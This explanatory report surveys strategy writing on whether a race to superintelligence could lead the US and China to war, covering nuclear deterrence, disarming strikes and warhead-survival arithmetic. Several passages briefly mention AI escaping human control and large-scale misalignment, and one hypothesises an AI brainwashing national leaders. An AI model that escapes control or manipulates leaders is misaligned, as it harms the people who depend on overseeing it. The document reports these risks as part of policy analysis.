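# The risk of a US–China war over superintelligence, and proposals to prevent it

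## What do people fear about the arrival of superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, but American and Chinese companies are improving AI quickly. Many strategists worry about what the two governments might do to each other if one of them came close to having it.

People fear that the arrival of superintelligence could lead the United States and China into a war that neither government wants. If one country came close to building a technology that could overturn the balance of power, the other could not be sure how its rival would use it and would have little time to find out. The country that was behind might then prefer a dangerous confrontation to being helpless later, even though both countries have nuclear weapons. The leading country could anticipate this, which would give it a reason to hurry and to hide its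 work.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) link the worry to a view held by students of international relations since Thucydides, that uneven growth and the shifts of power that follow from it are a cause of war. They also list reasons for hope. Very capable AI might make scarcity a weaker motive for conflict, help inspectors monitor arms control agreements, reduce misperception in a crisis and let countries make binding promises. They think it is very hard to predict which of these effects would prevail.

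### The technology and what it might give its owner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most mental tasks, though definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues require performance at least as good as that of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of them. Superintelligence would be far more capable than either definition requires. Strategy papers often blur the distinction, and some write "AGI" where they seem to mean superintelligence. The difference matters for any argument about war, because millions of tireless AI engineers of ordinary ability would be a large asset to an army, while AI engineers far better than any human might give it a different kind of advantage.

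The usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability as AI does the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could also improve the chips it runs on and the means of making them. Sceptics answer that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything outside the laboratory. The disagreement is largely about speed. Governments could adapt gradually if superintelligence took decades to follow AGI, but they would have to improvise if it took months.

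All of this needs compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute is the part of AI that export controls, inspectors and missiles can most easily reach, because data centres can't be carried out of a building on a memory stick the way algorithms can. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the US and China another reason to fight over the island.

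The first state to build superintelligence could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way over all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his wording as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The advantage depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up, which depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If AI ability doubles every two years, its systems are about 19% more capable than its rival's. If ability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. Much of the debate is about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because a six-month lead that is a nuisance at the slower rate is possibly a catastrophe at the faster one.

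In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use the narrower term "decisive military advantage" for superiority over states that lack superintelligence. They write that the leading state would not necessarily gain this advantage if powerful AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

### Deterrence, and the two kinds of first attack

Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to anyone's dominance. Under mutual assured destruction, neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering ruin in return. This depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect that ability by keeping missiles in submarines or on mobile launchers, where an enemy will struggle to find them. Striking first is suicidal as long as enough of these missiles would survive a surprise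 attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that superintelligence could give a country, depending on whether nuclear deterrence survives. "Subnuclear dominance" would come from weapons that leave the rival's nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance itself and let the winner decide the rival's fate. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, though subnuclear dominance might still be frightening enough to fight over.

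Fear of superintelligence can do damage well before it exists. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The second state responds in kind, and both end up more heavily armed and more suspicious than when they began. AI is unusually likely to create this dilemma. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its models are designing medicines or missiles, and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Two governments looking at the same facts could reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger.

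A government may strike first for one of two reasons, which are often confused. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent; Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are the usual example. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. Most of the literature on superintelligence is about prevention. A country might bomb or hack its rival's data centres, with no attack under way, because it feared that it would later be unable to defend itself. Pre-emption becomes a concern at a later stage. Rendall and colleagues warn that if each side in a crisis suspected that the other could soon disarm it, both might become quick to attack, even if the suspicion were false.

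### From Bostrom to the strategy papers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied most of the vocabulary. His account of strategy centred on AI projects, which might be quite small, and he asked whether a single project could end up dictating the future. He treated governments as powers that might monitor such projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment from the same reading group, summarises the "race dynamic" he described: when several projects are close to success and the first will reap large benefits, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. The policy researcher Miles Brundage commented there that the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, since safety and capability need not conflict.

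The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised an early doubt about decisive advantage in a contribution to Grace's summary. Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. A superpower would need a much smaller jump. A country that already produces about a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple it to match all the others combined. But Christiano's point about the spread of technology still applies, because countries also trade, copy and spy.

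Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, focused on rivalry between countries. In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) warned of an "extraordinarily volatile and dangerous period" around the emergence of superintelligence. If the United States and China were neck and neck, each would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of the other's, leaving no room to slow down for safety, while new weapons repeatedly upset deterrence. He thought that having a lead of two years instead of two months could be crucial, and that superintelligence might even enable a country to overcome a rival's nuclear forces.

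Aschenbrenner's essay is best read as an early statement of the fear, since much of its evidence dates from mid-2024. He rated Chinese models as, at best, equal to those of second-tier American laboratories, and wrote that an all-out Chinese effort would come "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. He expected the early automation of software engineering to be one of the signs that would alert the Party.

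Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman replied in January 2025 that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. In March 2025 Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They proposed a form of deterrence adapted to AI.

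Work from 2026 is more cautious about how power would change hands. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, and might find that doing so fails or is not worthwhile. But it also concludes that the push toward AGI could raise the risk of military conflict in several ways. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: a rival may overtake, the competition may trigger a war, or people may lose control of the AI. The third has no close precedent in earlier arms races, and it complicates the other two because a state could win the race and still be unable to control its AI.

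### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now does a substantial and growing share of the work of improving AI, with people still directing it. In August Anthropic, a leading American AI company, reported that its Claude models write a "large majority" of its production code and that its research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The abilities of these systems are uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported in November that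 OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They do well at monitoring training runs but fail about three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Original ideas seem harder still. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether recent frontier models could invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time.

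The loop that Good described is partly closed, and nobody knows how long the rest will take. This is awkward for governments, because they would have to act to prevent an intelligence explosion before there is proof that one is happening. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and they told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

### Five views of what to do

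Opinions about the danger fall into five broad camps, which overlap somewhat. Aschenbrenner, for instance, also wanted a non-proliferation agreement, but he wanted Washington to offer it only once the United States was clearly going to win.

1. Win with a long lead: the United States and its allies should get far enough ahead to afford caution and then set the rules for everyone else, by diplomatic pressure or, in the harsher variant that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes, by forcibly stopping all other AI programmes.
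2. Deter by threat of sabotage: under what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to cripple the project.
3. Show restraint: the leading state should make it believable that it would not use superior AI to threaten its rivals' survival, so that they have less reason to attack while they still can.
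4. Agree on verified limits: both countries should restrict or halt the development of the most dangerous systems, under monitoring good enough for each to know that the other is complying.
5. Doubt the premise: a decisive advantage or a war is unlikely, in part because, as the political scientist James Fearon argues, nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

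## Could superintelligence let one country overpower a nuclear-armed rival?

Superintelligence probably would not let a country overpower a nuclear-armed rival that has a large, well-hidden arsenal and time to adapt. A country with superintelligence might win almost any conventional battle and still not dare to invade the United States or China, because it would first have to destroy or block practically all of its rival's nuclear weapons. This conclusion could be wrong if technology improves faster than the defender can respond, or if a single failure disables a whole arsenal at once.

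### The case that it could

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can decide a war. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. *Situational Awareness* puts the coalition's losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights.

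He thinks being one to three years ahead in superintelligence could produce a military lead of that size. Billions of automated scientists might do a century of military research in under a decade. At that pace, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. Robot factories would then make the new weapons in enormous numbers.

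The comparison is weak because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If Saddam Hussein had been able to destroy several American cities, there might have been no ground war in which better tank sights could matter. Aschenbrenner recognises that he needs a further argument, and claims that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces from within, and that factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As evidence that missile defence can work, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. But the remaining 1% is about three, which would do limited damage with conventional warheads but could destroy Israel's main cities with nuclear ones.

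The Gulf War is much better evidence for "subnuclear dominance", which leaves a rival's nuclear deterrent intact, than for a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn it. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists weapons that might bring about each. Next-generation drones and devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse could give subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly might come from a "transparent ocean" where submarines could no longer hide, the ability to locate every mobile launcher, or a missile shield that stopped all retaliation. The paper does not estimate how likely any of these inventions is, and it allows for others that nobody has thought of.

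The most detailed recent argument that one country could overpower a nuclear-armed rival doesn't depend on superintelligence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the technologies for a disarming strike mostly exist already and that cost is the only obstacle. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country that tries to build a shield will go broke. AI might reverse this by the mid-2030s by automating most of the design, testing and paperwork that make aerospace hardware expensive. If the leading country's interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the shield would become affordable.

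Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate how far costs could fall. Research and development make up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales another 21% to 22%. Even if AI did all of that for free, their total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper because AI could do the same kinds of work for suppliers. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Such savings seem plausible for specialised electronics made in small batches, but less so for metal and welding.

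How quickly weapons improve matters as much as cost. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired a working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces, and Moscow would have been strongly tempted to attack first. In reality, weapons have improved slowly enough for rivals to protect their deterrents, but rivals might not have time to do so if AI compressed decades of military research into a few years.

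### Finding and stopping the weapons

An attacker could try to disarm a nuclear power by destroying its weapons on the ground and at sea, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or intercepting the missiles in flight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable, as they explain in the *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" and in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Fearon reaches the same conclusion more firmly in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

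Submarines are the hardest target. Pimpale proposes searching for them from orbit. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites with lasers might find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. Winter-Levy thinks most such schemes will fail because of the physics of the sea. Searchers would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of water that is almost opaque to radar and distorts sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A navy could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a cruder suggestion that, if submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines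 in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Enemy submarines couldn't follow them there, but satellites could still search for them.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a secret 1983 American study which found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. This is probably the closest any country has come since the 1950s to being able to disarm a large nuclear power. It shows that such a power can become temporarily vulnerable, and that its rival may still decide not to attack.

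Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can keep moving and hide under netting or in tunnels. In peacetime, however, most of these trucks sit in known garrisons, so Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order retaliation. The attacker would have to track down only the few submarines the victim had at sea.

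A rival government could defeat this plan by sending more trucks onto the road and more submarines to sea, so the plan depends on not alarming it. A country would probably struggle to deploy a global radar network and tens of thousands of interceptors without alarming anyone. Pimpale suggests that it might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as data centres in space, but admits that one successful spy could ruin the plan.

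Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. The United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each about 55% accurate, and Pimpale imagines roughly 100,000 in orbit. Fearon replies that a nuclear weapon doesn't have to arrive on a missile. Smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and a state facing perfect missile defences could hide small nuclear devices in drug shipments. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

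An attack on command systems looks more promising, because the attacker wouldn't need to find the weapons first. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the weapons aren't connected to any network, so hackers can't reach them directly, and that much of the hardware could run on 1950s technology. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch, so an assassination might briefly prevent any launch.

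Fearon expects any such paralysis to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored contact. A state that feared this could isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. Some states also have systems meant to retaliate even after losing their command networks, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview.

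### How many warheads would get through?

Even a small failure rate per warhead can make a first strike unlikely to destroy a whole arsenal. Suppose a country has 400 warheads, and a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all of them is 0.99^400, or about 1.8%, and on average four survive.

If a defence also stops 90% of the warheads that survive the strike, each warhead has a 1% chance of surviving and then a 10% chance of getting past the defence, or one in a thousand overall. The chance that none of the 400 arrives is 0.999 to the power of 400, or about 67%, so there is about a one in three chance that at least one reaches its target. To cut this to one in twenty with the same defence, the strike would need about a 99.87% chance of destroying each warhead.

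Real arsenals are larger than this. In January 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, about 1,770 of them deployed, and that China had at least 600. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, no treaty has capped American deployments since New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

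The table applies the same assumptions (99% destroyed, 90% of the rest intercepted) to arsenals of different sizes.

| Warheads | Average number surviving the strike | Chance that none survives | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 10% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.8% | 33% |
| 600 (China's estimated total) | 6 | 0.2% | 45% |
| 1,770 (deployed American warheads) | 18 | less than one in a million | 83% |

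The row for China probably overstates its safety against a surprise attack. SIPRI believed that China stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, and an attacker might not need to hit each warhead separately if many were stored together.

The example's weakest assumption is that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose a cyberattack has a 50% chance of preventing the entire arsenal from launching until the attacker has destroyed it. The strike and the defence then matter only if the cyberattack fails, and the chance that a warhead arrives falls from 33% to about 17%. If the cyberattack had a 90% chance of success, the figure would be about 3%. Disabling all the warheads at once in this way is much easier than finding and destroying them one at a time, so backup command systems may strengthen a deterrent more than extra missiles would.

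The attacker's failures can also share a single cause. Suppose the whole strike depends on one tracking system that works perfectly 99% of the time and fails completely the other 1%. Four warheads still survive on average, as in the first example, but the chance of destroying all 400 rises from 1.8% to 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases, all 400 survive and about 40 get past the defence. Warheads on a submarine also survive or are destroyed together, and a single boat may carry as many as 200. Even today's American interceptors might be able to stop four stray warheads, but they could not stop the full load of one missed submarine.

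### Would a leader ever trust the odds?

The 99% in these examples is generous, and nobody would know whether it was true. Fearon argues that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once and that no country could rehearse it realistically. AI could run better simulations, but they would still rest on assumptions about an event that has never happened. The defender can add to the uncertainty with decoys. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a claim that an AI system knows the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty.

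*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports the conclusion of a forthcoming paper by Coates that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. In an example with 400 independent warheads, the expected harm is 0.4 of a nuclear explosion, probably over a large city. It is hard to think of a gain that would justify this risk to a government whose survival was not at stake.

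A believer in superintelligence may object that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them, a comparison that Rendall and colleagues borrow. Fearon calls this sort of argument "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which the players invent the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, no policy makes sense except to destroy it everywhere at once. He instead asks what even a superintelligence could not do. It couldn't predict a plan of attack that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, and it couldn't forecast the exact course of a war, because it couldn't get the necessary information. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

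Fearon's reasoning is strong against every method described so far, but it can't rule out new ones. An attacker would face uncertainty too, because its leaders would have to risk their own cities on an invention they had never used in war and perhaps did not understand. The sceptics' case is weaker if AI improves very fast, since most of their countermeasures take time to build. Lalwani accepts that such rapid improvement "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence.

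### What would an advantage buy if deterrence held?

Superintelligence would give a country less power over a nuclear-armed rival than the phrase "military dominance" suggests. Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make an American invasion very unlikely. They have also helped it resist decades of pressure to give them up.

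A nuclear arsenal may not protect a country's interests when its survival is not at stake. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI could win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers rarely threaten a nuclear strike. If the United States lost the race, they write, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but would lose the power to police the globe, because it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Taiwan falls between those two cases. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on the island. The outcome would then depend on how much nuclear risk each government would run for Taiwan.

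Even a conventional victory might be harder than the Gulf War suggests. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) argues that even a perfectly intelligent commander would lose a good part of the time, because competent opponents make themselves unpredictable and some of the most brilliant victories were gambles. Germany defeated France in 1940 by sending its main force through the Ardennes, where the French and British could have cut it off if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

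Weisiger similarly points out that both sides in Ukraine have answered new drones with jamming and simple nets, and that modern firepower destroys equipment so fast that the rate of resupply limits what any clever system can achieve. The war is good evidence about rivals who can copy and adapt within months, but it would be a poor guide if one side's weapons improved too quickly for the other to catch up, as Aschenbrenner expects. Weisiger also notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

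CNAS looks beyond the battlefield and proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control of the AI
- downstream political effects.

AGI could weaken the country that builds it, most clearly through loss of control and perhaps also through political upheaval at home. To gain power from its AGI, the country would also have to find valuable tasks that the AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives. Fearon points out that for an army, this involves thousands of small decisions about production and use. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, and that this depends more on government and society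 than on AI.

### Why the belief matters even if the advantage is impossible

Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it or what it could really do. Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but think that a sufficiently frightened rival might risk nuclear war to prevent one. Preventive attack is the most dramatic response, but governments also have several others that look defensive.

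The threatened rival could expand its arsenal or decide to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Pimpale expects such changes to begin before anyone has finished building the satellites and interceptors for missile defence. Goldstein and Salib worry about more extreme steps. A government afraid of losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might let more junior officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. All these measures would make a deterrent harder to disable, but most would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

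According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), fear of being left behind may push states to use more AI in nuclear command, which could bring new false alarms. Horowitz (2026) concludes that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. If so, the country with the smaller or more exposed arsenal, currently China, has more reason to worry.

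False confidence is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already hacked its forces, so both sides expect to win. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to calmly plan a first strike just because the odds had improved. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to strike. American leaders could point out that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer the world, but Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to rely on that precedent, possibly within minutes, while an early-warning system reported incoming missiles.

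## When would the danger be greatest, before superintelligence or after?

The danger would probably be greatest around the arrival of superintelligence, from the time one country seems about to pull far ahead until its rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself. Some strategists expect the danger to peak earlier, because neither government could tell how close the other was to superintelligence. Others expect it to peak later, because superintelligence might invent new weapons.

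CNAS divides the period into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one alone has it, and both have it. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe. Washington might then act on the belief that both countries were still far from AGI, while Beijing acted on the belief that the Americans were almost there.

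### The four phases

While both countries are pursuing AGI, each can test the other's public models and watch its larger data centres from space, but neither knows what the other's companies have not yet released. Each fears falling behind, and the obvious responses are to spend more, steal research and restrict the rival's supply of chips. War would be an extreme response while either side could still win the race. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China's leaders might even be content to come second. They could let American companies develop the technology first, then steal it and count on using it better. If that were their plan, they would have little reason to attack the laboratories they were stealing from.

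A country close to building superintelligence will know that it is close, but may not know whether its next model will be superintelligent. Its rival has to rely on hints, such as a spy's report or a sudden rise in a data centre's electricity use. The leader has reason to hurry and hide its work because it fears theft and sabotage, while the rival fears that its last chance to interfere is passing. Either country could be the rival, and CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

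If one country has AGI alone, its rival must guess whether the new system is slightly better than human experts or far beyond them. The rival could attack, steal the system, or rush to finish its own with fewer precautions. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Either would be a much less dangerous way to end a monopoly than bombing. Mueller points out that the country with AGI could also attack to preserve its advantage, so both sides have a motive to strike in this phase.

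Once both countries have AGI, neither can prevent the other from getting it. But if AI is still improving quickly, either might suddenly move ahead again, and both might hand more military decisions to machines to keep up. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker state that was losing ground might automate even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Nuclear history suggests that this last phase might not be calm, since the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

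### Why the time after arrival could be worse

Aschenbrenner expects the most volatile period to begin when superintelligence emerges. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, a country with a lead of a few months could have substantially superhuman AI while its rival's AI was still at roughly human level. The first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons. A rival that believed this would think it had only months to act.

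The new weapons would then start to arrive. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, who conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" unless countries agree to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

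Diplomats would struggle to keep up with the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline about 14 years after the first Soviet atomic bomb, and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences after about 23. If technology moved ten times faster, governments would have about 17 months to set up a hotline and a little over two years to sign comparable treaties. If new weapons kept upsetting deterrence, as Aschenbrenner expects, governments would also have to keep negotiating new arrangements, because one that kept the peace one year might be useless the next.

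Superintelligence might also spread to other countries and to terrorists. Aschenbrenner's example is North Korea, which according to American intelligence has a biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. If it stole a superintelligent model, it could put millions of artificial scientists to work on the problem. Fearon, who thinks AGI would leave nuclear deterrence intact, shares this concern, and worries more about individuals and small groups than about states. But he also thinks the danger could lead Washington and Beijing to cooperate, much as the United States and the Soviet Union found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

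Rapid industrial growth could make a temporary lead permanent. Aschenbrenner thinks that robots building more robots could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 4%, the first would be three times as large after five years and more than nine times as large after ten. By then the slower country might have copied its rival's AI but still have far fewer factories. If its leaders foresaw this, they would have a reason to fight early.

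These arguments all assume that the leading country could quickly turn intelligence into power. They also apply less to a rival with a large, well-hidden nuclear arsenal, which could probably deter an invasion however small its share of the world economy became.

### Why the time before arrival could be worse

Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the danger is greatest in the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone knows that something powerful is coming but not who is close to building it. This uncertainty worsens the security dilemma. Private companies add to the problem because they do most of the work on their own schedules, and a foreign government might mistake a commercial decision for a national one. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a disastrous mistake. Kreps therefore thinks that moving quickly could be safer than moving slowly, provided that governments can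 watch each other's progress.

Kreps also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage once it exists. A government could use it to predict the economic effects of sanctions or how its rival would interpret a blockade. If American and Chinese systems made similar predictions, the two governments would be less likely to misread each other. She suggests that governments and companies run separate systems and agree on common ways of testing them. She considers a single system under the United Nations politically and technically implausible.

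Kreps's argument is weakest where it assumes that governments could follow each other's progress by observing test results and the scale of training, because a close race gives both sides a reason to conceal them. She acknowledges that a state could end up at a disadvantage if it opened up while its rival stayed secretive. The arrival of AGI wouldn't necessarily end the uncertainty, because governments would then want to know what their rival's system could do, which may be harder to find out than how close the rival was to building it. A leader could also learn from a good forecast that a surprise attack would succeed.

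Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as evidence that uncertainty is dangerous. It probably is, but all of these crises happened after the United States had built the bomb, so they arguably support the view that the danger is greater after superintelligence. Kreps also assumed, in 2025, that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. On that timeline, hurrying has some appeal because it could shorten decades of suspicion. But if AGI is only a few years away, hurrying would avoid much less suspicion and would mostly reduce the time available for precautions. Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

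Mueller puts less weight on timing. He argues that AI could cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to attack and deterrence also failed. Most writing about AI concentrates on motives, but states have always had plenty of motives, and wars between them are rare, partly because leaders seldom take risks they know to be large. Some leaders do take such risks because they think peace would be just as bad, as Japan's did in 1941. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they expected to lose the race decisively. If he is right, the danger is greatest when the losing side gives up hope, which could happen before or after AGI arrives, or during a false alarm.

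Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on a country's AI projects:

- make it likely to fail, by hiding, hardening or duplicating the facilities
- make it costly, by threatening to retaliate
- make peace more attractive, by offering reassurance or a share of the benefits.

These measures can conflict. Hiding data centres adds to the uncertainty that worries Kreps, but opening them to inspection may help a rival target them. Threats also work poorly against small covert attacks, since a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. This supports Kreps's view, because years of deniable sabotage before AGI arrived could start a war that neither government would have chosen openly. Mueller recommends spare capacity and better methods of tracing attacks, which protect a country without threatening anyone else.

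### How fast could the shift be?

The best recent evidence comes from AI companies' own records. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's results from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The results are given as "loss", which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has not seen before. Pachocki hoped AI companies would use the figures to agree on shared limits.

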